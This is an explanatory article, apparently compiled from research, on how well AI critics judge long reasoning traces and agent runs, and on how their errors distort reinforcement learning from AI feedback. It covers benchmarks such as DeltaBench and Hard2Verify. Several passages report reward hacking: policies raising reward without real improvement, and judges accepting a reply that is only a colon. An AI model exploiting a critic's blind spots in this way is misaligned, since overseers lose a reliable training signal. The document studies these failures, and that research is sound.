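# Can AI critics judge long reasoning traces, and how do their errors limit reinforcement learning from AI feedback?

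## How a critic's verdict becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model using another model's judgements as the reward. The model under training, called the policy, writes answers to a set of questions. A critic, meaning any model that judges another model's output, reads the answers and accepts, rejects or scores them. An algorithm then adjusts the policy to make answers like the accepted ones more likely. The method is cheap because no person has to look at the answers, but this also means that the critic's mistakes shape the policy in the same way as its correct verdicts.

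Much of what critics now read consists of reasoning traces, the chains of intermediate steps that current models write before answering hard questions. A trace may run to tens of thousands of tokens (the word-pieces in which these models read and write). Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, distinguish the query, the trace that follows it and the final answer. The boundaries between steps are partly a matter of convention. Some researchers split the trace at sentences or blank lines, while others have a language model split it.

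### Where AI feedback came from

RLAIF began as a way to train a harmless assistant. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic set out to do this without any human labels of harmful outputs. They wrote a "constitution" of about ten principles. In the first stage, a model answered prompts designed to draw out harmful replies, criticized its own reply against one of the principles and rewrote it, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the rewrites. In the second stage, the model wrote two replies to each prompt, and a model chose the one that better fitted a principle. The researchers used these choices to train a preference model, which scores single replies, and used its scores as the reward. Humans still supplied the labels for helpfulness, so the original RLAIF combined human and AI feedback.

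*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared AI feedback directly with human feedback. Human evaluators preferred the AI-feedback policy's summaries to those of an untreated baseline 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the human-feedback policy. For helpful dialogue the figures were 63% and 64%, and neither difference was statistically significant. The AI-feedback policy gave harmless replies 88% of the time, compared with 76% for the human-feedback policy. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. They also noted that the preference model becomes less accurate as the policy changes, because it learns from the early policy's answers. When they instead had a language model score each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, the results were at least as good.

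Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) found in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that fine-tuning on demonstrations written by GPT-4, with no feedback step, beat existing RLAIF recipes. Popular recipes had used a weaker model, such as GPT-3.5, to write the demonstrations for the initial fine-tuning and a stronger one, such as GPT-4, as the critic. The result suggests that most of the apparent benefit of the feedback came from access to a better model.

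Human and AI feedback also differ in the kind of error they contain. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as the reverse. Annotators disagree with one another and with themselves, but much of that noise averages out over many labels. A model that misjudges a certain kind of answer tends to misjudge it every time, so more labels from the same model do not help. The early comparisons with human feedback used short texts, and the task was to judge which of two replies people would like better. They do not answer the harder question of whether a critic can follow a long derivation and find the step that fails.

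### The training loop

The best-known recipe for training reasoning models at first used a program, not a model, as the critic. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning model, describes training steps in which the policy wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A program compared the final answer with an answer key or ran the policy's code against tests, and a minor rule rewarded the right format. Over 10,400 steps, the policy's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLAIF uses the same loop but replaces the program's judgement with a model's.

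DeepSeek's researchers turned the rewards into updates with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which they had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Older methods train an additional model, about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. (Textbooks call that predictor a "critic" too, though it is a different thing from a judge of outputs.) GRPO does away with it and compares several answers to the same question with one another. The advantage of an answer, which sets how strongly the update reinforces it, is

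A = (r − m) / s

where r is the answer's reward, m the mean reward of its group and s the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the tokens of that answer more likely in future, a negative one makes them less likely. When the reward arrives only at the end, every token in the answer gets the same advantage. A blunder in the middle of an accepted trace therefore receives as much encouragement as the step that cracked the problem.

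Suppose the policy writes four answers to a question and only the first is right. A perfect critic returns the rewards (1, 0, 0, 0). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43 (dividing by four; some software divides by three), so the right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer has about −0.58. The table shows how single errors change these advantages.

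| What the critic does | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Judges all four correctly | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Wrongly accepts the second answer | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| Wrongly rejects the first answer | 0, 0, 0, 0 | no signal |
| Makes both mistakes | 0, 1, 0, 0 | −0.58, 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 |

If the critic accepts one wrong answer, that answer gets the same reinforcement as the right one. The other two answers are also penalized more than before, although the critic judged them correctly. If the critic instead rejects the right answer, all four rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from the question.

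The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by s produces large advantages in groups where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, because the standard deviation of those groups is small. If the critic accepts one answer out of 16, that answer's advantage is the square root of 15, about 3.87, which is the maximum for a group of that size with a yes-or-no reward. So when a question is so hard that all 16 answers are wrong, and the critic mistakenly accepts one, that wrong answer gets the strongest possible reinforcement. Some later versions of the algorithm leave out the division.

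### What different critics read and return

The loop is indifferent to where the rewards come from. Critics differ a good deal in how much of the policy's output they see.

| Kind | Reads | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | the final answer and an answer key | right or wrong |
| Process reward model (PRM) | the question and the trace | a score for each step |
| Generative critic | the question, the answer and usually the trace | a written assessment, then a verdict or mark |
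| Rubric judge | the answer or trace and a list of criteria | a score for the criteria met |

An answer checker is usually a program, but a model is used when answers are worded freely, as in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). A program that compares strings may treat even "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers, all of which were mathematically identical to the key.

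A PRM is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a number. The number's meaning depends on the training labels, which may be judgements of whether a step is valid or estimates of how likely the policy is to reach the right answer from that point. Lee and Hockenmaier insist on distinguishing validity from usefulness, since an invalid step can still lead to the right answer.

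A generative critic needs no special layer and often no special training. Developers can prompt an ordinary language model to judge whether a whole trace is correct, find its first error or check a particular step. A rubric judge works through a list of criteria, which may be specific to the question. Developers use rubrics mostly where there is no single right answer, but a rubric can also list the steps that a sound solution to a mathematics problem must contain.

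Many tasks need an AI critic because rules can't grade them. A short story has no answer key, and a written proof or a piece of medical advice has no final number to check. DeepSeek used rules wherever it could and a reward model for creative writing. It avoided reward models on reasoning tasks because it had seen reward hacking in large training runs, where the policy's reward rose without the improvement it was meant to measure. Even for general conversation, *DeepSeek-R1* used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its second round of reinforcement learning, since more steps might have led to hacking.

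### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Checking only the final answer can also miss bad reasoning. A pupil who reduces 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this example for one of six ways in which a small model trained on answers alone reached right answers by bad reasoning. The most frequent was applying an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out zero. In what the paper calls Miracle Steps, the trace goes through confused or failed attempts and then simply states the correct result.

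The researchers suspect that memory plays a large part in Miracle Steps. When they made the model answer without reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely answers for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps, against 63% of the problems with other kinds of bad reasoning. Larger models also reached right answers by unsound reasoning. On a set of 32 questions, this was true of 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates come from 2025 models and from questions the researchers picked because the small model got them right only by unsound means, so they are weak evidence about ordinary questions.

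*FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the case in which the final answer matches the key but at least one step of the trace is logically invalid. The paper reports such flaws in 20–40% of correct answers from three models. During training, the share stayed near 30% even as accuracy rose, so rewarding answers alone was not correcting the reasoning. A language model, Qwen3-32B, detected the flaws, and its errors affect these percentages. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a higher figure, 51.8%, for correct answers to olympiad-level problems in ProcessBench, a harder benchmark made up of solutions with marked errors.

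Right answers with flawed reasoning may not always harm training. When Ding and colleagues gave them the same reward as wrong answers, the policy improved more slowly at first but ended up better. They took this to mean that shortcuts help a weak policy reach its first right answers, but later keep it from learning the whole derivation. A critic that reads the trace can distinguish right answers with flawed reasoning from those with sound reasoning, provided it judges the reasoning correctly.

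### Counting a critic's errors

A critic's errors are measured against a gold label, a trusted verdict that may come from a human expert, an answer key or a test. A false positive is a wrong answer or step that the critic accepts, and a false negative is a correct one that it rejects. The false positive rate is the share of wrong items the critic accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of correct items it rejects. Both rates depend on whether the gold label marks right answers or valid reasoning. Accepting the pupil's 1/4 is correct under the first standard but a false positive under the second.

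Critics can make different kinds of errors. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Researchers often combine the two error rates into J, which is 1 minus their sum. J is about 0.90 for the checker and 0.50 for the language model.

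A critic with fixed error rates gives a far less reliable training signal on problems the policy usually gets wrong than on problems it usually gets right. At the language model's rates, if 10 of 100 answers to a hard question are correct, the critic accepts about 8 of those 10 and about 30 of the 90 wrong ones, so nearly four-fifths of the answers it rewards are wrong. If 90 of 100 answers to an easy question are correct, about 4% of the answers it rewards are wrong.

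When a critic returns a score, both rates depend on the threshold for accepting an answer. The AUC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold, is the probability that the critic scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, on general questions with human gold labels, a rule-based checker reached 0.61, a model-based one 0.69, and a score based on the policy's own probability of producing the reference answer about 0.90. But because the AUC summarizes the ranking over all thresholds, a critic with a high AUC may still accept too many wrong answers at the threshold used in training.

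Gold labels can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi estimate that about 20% of labels are wrong in PRM800K, a large public set of judgements on single reasoning steps. Some apparent critic errors are therefore label errors, and a critic that agrees perfectly with such labels has learned their mistakes.

### Are imperfect critics good enough?

Checking is often easier than solving, and the case for relying on critics starts there. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei (2025) gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to fill in but only a moment to verify. Jan Leike (2022) uses the example of peer review in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. Four reviewers spend about twelve hours on a conference paper that took more than a thousand hours to write, yet review committees agree on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. Leike also cites the common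 belief among computer scientists that P ≠ NP, which would mean that finding a solution is fundamentally harder than checking one for a large class of problems. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) adds that when a critic can only estimate quality, selecting by its judgement still raises the expected quality but doesn't guarantee a correct result.

On this view, a critic can often be wrong as long as it moves the policy in the right direction on average. It can even be weaker than the policy. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) found that a strong model improved with critiques from a weaker one, even when the critiques gave only a general direction for revision. This is encouraging for critiques used as advice, since a strong model can use a vague hint, but less so for rewards, which give the policy only a number.

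Both Wei and Leike allow for exceptions. Checking every claim in an essay may take longer than writing it, and Leike warns that inputs built to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones. Those who distrust critics argue that reinforcement learning produces such inputs without any intent to deceive, because the policy tries many answers and the algorithm strengthens whatever the critic accepts. Gupta and Joshi cite language-model judges that approve a response containing only a colon. If the policy finds such a trick and can repeat it at will, it can exploit the false positive, so a low error rate measured before training offers little protection.

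Some developers prefer to take rewards only from tests, answer keys and formal proofs that a computer checks. DeepSeek did this for reasoning tasks in 2025, arguing that rules resist manipulation. Each check guarantees only what it tests. An answer key accepts a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning, a test suite can miss a bug, and a proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, which may not be the statement anyone meant to prove. These developers must also leave most medical advice and nearly all writing out of reinforcement learning, or find another reward for them.

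## Finding the errors in a long chain of thought

Mistakes are difficult for a critic to find in a long reasoning trace. A model working on a hard problem may try an approach, abandon it, check a result, start again, and make an error that it repairs two pages later. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeltaBench, a benchmark that tests critics on such traces.

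### How people labelled the traces

DeltaBench contains 1,236 traces from three early reasoning models: QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Of these traces, 562 cover mathematics, 373 cover programming, and the rest cover science and general reasoning. The average trace has 4,418 tokens and the longest has 13,246.

Traces this long have too many steps for people to label one at a time, so the researchers split each trace at its blank lines and had GPT-4 group the resulting steps into sections. Each section covers one sub-task, such as analysing the problem or checking a result. The average trace has 16 sections.

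Annotators with master's degrees or doctorates then marked whether each section contained an error, helped towards the answer, introduced a new strategy or reflected on earlier work. For a section with an error, they also recorded the first wrong step, explained the mistake and corrected it. Three annotators and two reviewers worked on each trace, which cost about $15 to annotate. They judged 27% of the reasoning redundant and about two-thirds of the models' reflections useless, so a critic must look for errors among a lot of material that doesn't contribute to the answer.

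### Scores in early 2025

Each generative critic read a whole trace and listed every section it thought was wrong. Precision is the share of the listed sections that really were wrong, and recall is the share of the wrong sections that the critic listed. The researchers combined the two for each trace as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and averaged the result over all traces. Suppose 2 of 16 sections are wrong, and a critic lists three sections, only one of them correctly. Its precision is 1/3, its recall is 1/2 and its F1 is 40%. The best critic in the study, GPT-4-turbo, averaged 40.8%.

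| Critic | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 37.4% | 57.2% | 40.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.4% | 49.9% | 37.8% |
| GPT-4o | 32.5% | 36.5% | 30.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (best PRM) | 35.0% | 30.3% | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.7% | 29.2% | 28.4% |
| o1-preview | 30.6% | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| o1-mini | 22.9% | 22.9% | 19.9% |

The reasoning models of the time (DeepSeek-R1, o1-preview and o1-mini) were no better critics than ordinary models. He and colleagues examined the failures and found that small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 often tried to answer the question instead of judging the trace. o1-preview tended to declare traces correct without checking them thoroughly. Some of the low scores therefore reflect a failure to do the task as instructed, which better training or prompting might fix.

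Most critics were best at finding calculation errors and worst at finding errors of strategy. DeepSeek-V3 had an F1 of 36% on calculation errors and 23% on strategy errors. A critic can check a sum by redoing it, but recognizing that an approach can't work requires understanding the problem and what the approach would lead to. Calculation errors were also less common than faulty reasoning in mathematics, making up 15% of the errors against 25%.

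### How the selection of traces and the PRM cutoff affect the scores

Because labelling was expensive, the researchers first used rules, code tests and language models to pick out traces that had probably gone wrong, and sent those to the annotators. The three reasoning models had answered 58% to 72% of the questions correctly, depending on the subject, so an unfiltered sample would have contained mostly traces with right answers.

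This selection favours critics that flag errors readily, because the set contains few sound traces on which they could raise false alarms. GPT-4-turbo may have benefited, since it flagged more sections than the other critics at about the same precision. The critic in the example above had one hit and two false alarms. If it also raised two false alarms on a trace with no errors, its precision over the two traces would fall from 33% to 20%. A critic used in training regularly judges sound traces. The selection probably also removed many traces that reached the right answer by bad reasoning, which an answer key can't catch.

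The PRMs' results depend heavily on a different choice, the cutoff below which a section counts as flagged. The researchers used

t = μ − σ

where μ is the mean of a PRM's scores over the whole dataset and σ is their standard deviation. They chose this "Z-score" rule because cutoffs tuned on other datasets might not suit long traces. It works for a PRM that gives most sections a high score and a few a much lower one. But if a PRM's scores run from 0 to 1 with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.35, the cutoff is −0.05 and the PRM can never flag anything.

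The rule seems to have understated the ability of at least one PRM. A small PRM from Skywork had an F1 of only 3.1%, yet the section it scored lowest was wrong in 32% of traces. A PRM based on Llama 3.1 had a higher F1, 12.0%, but its lowest-scored section was wrong in only 13% of traces.

He and colleagues also tried flagging the sections with the lowest 5% of all scores. The best PRM's F1 then rose from 29.2% to 46.5%, higher than GPT-4-turbo's. They regarded this as an overestimate, since the rule makes a PRM flag a fixed share of sections regardless of their content. The result also seems inconsistent with the rule as described. If each 16-section trace has at least one error, flagging 5% of all sections at the reported precision of 40% would catch about a third of the errors at most, but the reported recall is 74%. DeltaBench is therefore weak evidence on whether PRMs or generative critics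 are better.

### Newer critics on the same traces

*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh et al., 2026) tested newer models on 1,226 of the DeltaBench traces, leaving out ten of the longest because Claude Opus 4.6 returned empty responses to them. On DeltaBench's F1 measure, GPT-5.4 scored 47.2% and Opus 4.6 scored 43.4%. Single copies of gpt-oss-120b, a cheaper open model, scored 38–40%, and a panel of three copies that discussed their verdicts scored 47.9%. GPT-5.4's lead over GPT-4-turbo is about six points, and some of that may come from the prompt and scoring conventions used in *Reasoning Jury*.

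Their figures also allow an estimate of both error rates over all sections. GPT-5.4 missed about 38% of the faulty sections and wrongly flagged about 39% of the others, which gives a J of about 0.24. Opus 4.6 missed 49% and wrongly flagged 31%, for a J of about 0.20. These rates probably overstate the critics' errors somewhat, because Wang and colleagues followed DeltaBench's published scoring code, which also treats sections that annotators marked as not useful as faulty. A critic that didn't flag a harmless digression was therefore counted as missing an error.

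Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *LRBench and Judge-R1*, warn that people can miss subtle flaws in lengthy reasoning, so some of the gold labels may be wrong too. On their test of more than 100,000 medical, legal and academic-review items, leading judges also struggled with subtle reasoning errors in long contexts. The difficulty doesn't extend to all mathematical reasoning, though. GPT-5.4's balanced F1, the harmonic mean of its accuracy on correct items and its accuracy on wrong ones, was 62% on DeltaBench but 84% on Hard2Verify, a benchmark of olympiad solutions with about nine steps each.

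### Models judging their own traces

On DeltaBench, the three models that wrote the traces were all worse at judging their own than at judging the others'. The gap was largest for DeepSeek-R1, whose F1 was 36% lower on its own traces. This weighs against using one model as both policy and critic, though doing so would be convenient.

DeepSeek-R1 may have done worse on its own traces because it has trouble recognizing its own mistakes, but those traces were also harder to judge. Calculation errors, the easiest kind to find, made up 3% of the errors in DeepSeek-R1's traces and 18% of those in QwQ's. Separating the two explanations would require checking whether other critics also did worse on DeepSeek-R1's traces.

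A model may also detect an error without mentioning it. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted arithmetic mistakes such as "3 + 4 = 6" in the reasoning of small open models and let the models continue. On school mathematics problems, three versions of DeepSeek-R1 corrected the mistake in their reasoning less than 6% of the time. Yet in 55–78% of cases they carried the mistake through to a wrong conclusion in their reasoning and then gave the right final answer. Qwen3-4B recovered within its reasoning more often, in 43% of cases on the school problems and 82% on competition problems.

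The models still recovered on newly written problems, which they could not have memorized, and when the question was hidden, so they could not simply solve it again. Phan and colleagues also found a direction in the models' internal activations that separated these silent recoveries from ordinary runs. Strengthening this direction made the models better at identifying mistakes, which suggests that poor self-critique is partly a failure to use information the model already has. Without planted errors, silent recovery occurred in under 2% of answers, so it is unlikely to explain much of DeepSeek-R1's result on DeltaBench.

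### The effect of length

On DeltaBench, generative critics did best on traces of 1,000–3,000 tokens and markedly worse on those of 4,000–7,000. PRMs performed worse overall but more consistently across lengths, which He and colleagues attribute to PRMs scoring sections in sequence rather than processing the whole trace at once. But harder problems tend to produce longer traces, so the critics' decline may be partly due to harder mathematics.

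More recent evidence comes from agents, models that work on a task by taking actions such as running commands or editing files. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 1,423 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and biological data analysis. Each step consists of the agent's thought, its action and the environment's response. Annotators marked the first mistake, if any, in each run. A decision counted as a mistake only if it was wrong given what the agent knew at the time and led away from any path that could still solve the task. Two annotators working independently agreed well on whether a run contained a mistake (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.77) and on where it was (0.73).

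Six frontier models then read the runs and had to name the first mistake or say there was none. On the science runs, GPT-5.5 named the exact step in 63.2% of the flawed runs. On the much longer software runs, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so in 26.8%, and the worst, Claude Opus 4.6, in 7.2%. The best result on the computer-use runs was 32.3%.

The size of this drop is uncertain. Only 38 science runs contained a mistake, so the true rate behind the 63.2% could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 77%. Longer runs are also harder to guess on. A random guess would be right about one time in ten on a typical flawed science run, which has 9 or 10 steps, and about one time in 23 on a typical software run. That difference alone can't explain a fall from 63% to 27%, but the first mistake also comes later in software, at about the fourteenth step in the median run, compared with the third in science.

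Rahman and colleagues state that errors in locating the mistake were also largest on the longest runs within each domain, which would rule out differences between domains as the cause. But their paper has only a placeholder for the figure that should support this. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of tool-using agents, provides better support. On the longest quarter of runs in each of its datasets, critics' accuracy at finding the first error fell more than their accuracy at judging single steps. A Gemini model without extended thinking got much worse on these runs, while the version that reasoned before answering stayed fairly stable. If this holds for other models, letting a critic think longer could offset some of the effect of length.

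A critic can also score low because the record of the run is poor. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) make this point in *CatchBench* about 126 failed runs by groups of agents. The best method named the failed step 45% of the time, compared with 12% for random guessing. Rahman and colleagues' data has the same problem. Runs made with OpenHands, one of the agent tools, don't include the agent's thoughts, so a critic has to infer a reasoning error from the actions alone.

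### Knowing that there is an error and knowing where

Critics often came close to the mistake but missed the exact step. GPT-5.5 named the right step in 21.9% of flawed software runs, but came within three steps of it in 48.7%. Errors tend to cluster, which makes the first one hard to identify. In the software runs, 3% of the steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40% of those that followed a wrong one. A near miss may be good enough for a programmer looking for a bug, but if the critic's verdict sets the reward for each step, it penalizes a step that was sound or was wrong only because of an earlier error.

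To reward a whole run, a critic only has to judge whether it contains a mistake. Rahman and colleagues conclude that this is much easier than finding the mistake, and that only finding it gets harder as runs get longer. They cite detection F1 scores of 88% for computer use and 70% for software, two domains with runs of about equal length. But F1 depends on the share of runs that are flawed, and a critic that called every run flawed would score almost as well as the best judges in both domains.

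| | Science | Software | Computer use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed runs | 38 of 102 | 306 of 600 | 541 of 721 |
| Median steps in a flawed run | 9.5 | 23 | 24 |
| Best rate of naming the exact step | 63.2% | 26.8% | 32.3% |
| Best detection F1 | 80.0% | 69.9% | 88.2% |
| F1 from calling every run flawed | 54.3% | 67.5% | 85.7% |
| Best J for detection | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The last two rows are calculated from the run counts and the judges' published precision and recall. J doesn't depend on the share of flawed runs, and by that measure detection was also considerably better on the short science runs than on the long ones.

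The judges also erred in different directions. On software, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the flawed runs but rejected about 55% of the sound ones. Opus 4.6 rejected only about 17% of the sound runs but accepted 68% of the flawed ones. Training on GPT-5.5's verdicts would therefore leave many sound runs unrewarded, while training on Opus 4.6's would reinforce most of the flawed ones.

Training can make a critic better at locating mistakes. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters, on labelled software and computer-use runs, first by imitation and then with GRPO. They report that it located mistakes better than the frontier judges. Their reward multiplied Scout's accuracy on correct steps by its accuracy on wrong ones, so a critic that calls every step correct gets zero for its step judgements on a flawed run. Averaging the two accuracies would have given that critic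 50%.

When the researchers used Scout to choose among several attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of computer use, the chosen attempts succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 84.3% when they used Gemini 3.1 Pro. The advantage was smaller on software tasks, where Scout reached 78.0% and Gemini 75.8%, perhaps because most of Scout's training runs came from computer use.

### Steps that are missing

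Labels on individual steps are better suited to errors in a written step than to omissions. A proof that divides by x without ruling out zero may contain no false line, so a critic has to know that the zero case is needed to notice that it is missing.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, directly compared omissions with other errors. They took sound chains of reasoning about the morality of scenes in pictures and altered them by removing a necessary premise, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. They then asked 800 people and six models whether the reasoning contained an error.

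| Altered reasoning | People who reported an error | Range across six models |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 39% | 30–68% |
| Contradiction | 69% | 70–94% |
| Invented detail | 66% | 50–88% |

About 16% of people also reported an error in the unaltered reasoning. Some readers may have failed to report a missing premise because they thought it too obvious to need stating, rather than because they weren't paying attention.

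The models' verdicts on omissions were also unstable. Park and colleagues asked a model the same question five times about each of 50 chains with contradictions and 50 with omissions. It identified the contradictions every time. It identified omissions in 28% of calls and missed more than half of them in all five attempts.

The wording of the prompt made a large difference. With a general question about errors, a model caught 31% of the omissions and wrongly flagged 20% of the sound chains. A prompt that listed the possible types of error raised the catch rate to 79% without increasing false alarms. A prompt aimed specifically at omissions raised it to 90%, but the model then flagged half of the sound chains. The list therefore worked best overall, with a J (catch rate minus false-alarm rate) of about 0.6, compared with about 0.4 for the targeted prompt and 0.1 for the general question.

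These were short chains about moral questions, with errors that the researchers had planted, so the rates may be quite different for long mathematical traces. Park and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 examine reasoning that the six models had written themselves, without planted errors. Omissions were again the most common flaw, appearing in roughly 56–68% of this reasoning. The true share is uncertain because GPT-5.2 can also miss omissions or report ones that don't matter.

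## Grading olympiad proofs step by step

To grade a written proof, a critic has to judge the argument itself. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 29 critics on solutions that leading models of the time wrote for recent olympiad problems. These solutions are much shorter than the traces in DeltaBench, but a single unjustified claim can invalidate a proof.

### The solutions and the marking rule

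The researchers collected 80 problems from ten recent problem sets, including those of the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam, a North American undergraduate contest. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions divided into steps. After the researchers removed malformed solutions, 200 remained, with 1,860 steps in total.

Labelling the steps took 52 annotators more than 500 hours. Grading one solution took 90 minutes on average, and three rounds of review followed. The annotators judged 1,080 steps correct and 780 wrong. Only 42 of the 200 solutions had no wrong step, and Sonnet 4 wrote 4 of those.

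Annotators mark a step wrong if it contains a mistake, lacks sufficient justification, or depends on an earlier wrong step. Their guidelines give the example of a solution whose first step is 1 + 1 = 3 and whose second adds 5 to get 8. The second addition is correct, but the step is wrong because it uses the first result. Many school examiners would instead give credit for correct work that follows from a mistake. If a proof leaves out a case, the annotators mark the conclusion that needed it as wrong.

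Under this rule, a flawed solution has about five wrong steps on average. A critic that misses the original mistake will probably also accept the steps that depend on it, so the 780 wrong steps are not independent tests.

Pandit and colleagues set three tasks. In the step-level task, the critic labels every step as correct or wrong. The response-level task uses the same labels, but a solution counts as correct only if all its steps are. In the first-error task, the critic names the first wrong step or reports that there is none.

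ProcessBench (Zheng et al., 2024) uses only the first-error task. Its problems range from primary-school arithmetic to olympiad questions, and weaker models wrote the solutions. Only about 10% of its questions are open-ended, compared with 78.5% of the samples in Hard2Verify. When a question is not open-ended, a critic that has the correct answer can often reject a bad solution without following its reasoning.

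Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B had the top balanced F1 on ProcessBench, at 78.3%, but scored 37.3% on the same task in Hard2Verify. Llama-3.3-70B, an ordinary language model, fell from 58.0% to 2.5%. The benchmarks differ in their problems, the models that wrote the solutions and the standard of justification, so the drops have no single clear cause. The PRM's Hard2Verify score is still better than random guessing, because a critic that picked a step at random from a typical nine-step solution would score well below 37%. Pandit and colleagues describe the score as worse than random guessing because they assume that guessing would score 50%, which is the right figure for a yes-or-no verdict but not for picking out a step.

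### Weak critics accept almost every step

The step-level results show how the weaker critics failed.

| Critic | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | Plain accuracy | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 87.8% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% | 84.1% | 83.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.5% | 61.7% | 80.8% | 74.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.3% | 47.6% | 72.4% | 62.3% |
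| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 74.9% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% | 63.0% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4% | 10.1% | 61.4% | 18.4% |
| Accepting every step | 100% | 0% | 58.1% | 0% |

The accuracy column is calculated from the two published rates and the numbers of correct and wrong steps. A critic that accepted every step would be right 58% of the time, because 58% of the steps are correct. Llama-3.3-70B reaches 61% accuracy but misses nine out of ten errors.

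Balanced F1 combines the share of correct steps accepted, a, and the share of wrong steps caught, b:

balanced F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

For Llama-3.3-70B, balanced F1 is 2 × 0.984 × 0.101 / 1.085, or about 18%. An ordinary average would be 54%, because the high rate would offset the low one. Balanced F1 is at most twice the lower rate, so a critic can't get a high score by accepting everything.

The response-level results matter most for a critic that rewards whole solutions. GPT-5 accepted 36 of the 42 sound solutions and 10 of the 158 flawed ones. Sonnet 4 accepted 41 sound and 65 flawed solutions, and GPT-4.1 accepted 41 sound and 126 flawed. If each accepted solution earned a reward, flawed solutions would receive 22% of GPT-5's rewards, 61% of Sonnet 4's and 75% of GPT-4.1's. Without a critic, if every solution earned a reward, flawed solutions would receive 79%.

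The PRMs failed in a different way. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B caught only 22% of the wrong steps, but it flagged at least one step in 78% of the flawed solutions and 44% of the sound ones. In the flawed solutions, its first flag fell on the first wrong step only 28% of the time. Its flags therefore give some indication of whether a solution is flawed, but little indication of where the error is. The 44% is rough because it appears to come from only 18 sound solutions. Pandit and colleagues used 100 solutions to choose each PRM's cutoff, and the published rates are consistent with a test on the other 100, which included those 18.

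Even GPT-5 was better at detecting a flawed solution than at finding the flaw. It rejected 148 of the 158 flawed solutions, but when asked directly for the first wrong step, it identified that step correctly in only 99. Its first-error score rose from 69.7% to 75.7% when it labelled every step and the researchers used the first step it rejected as its answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained ten points this way, while Seed-OSS-36B, a weaker open model, lost almost twelve. Pandit and colleagues suggest that labelling each step makes a critic inspect the solution more closely, which helps only if it can judge the steps well.

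The researchers read Seed-OSS-36B's assessments and found that it often accepted claims with too little support. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two polynomials agree at a single point and then treated them as identical. Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

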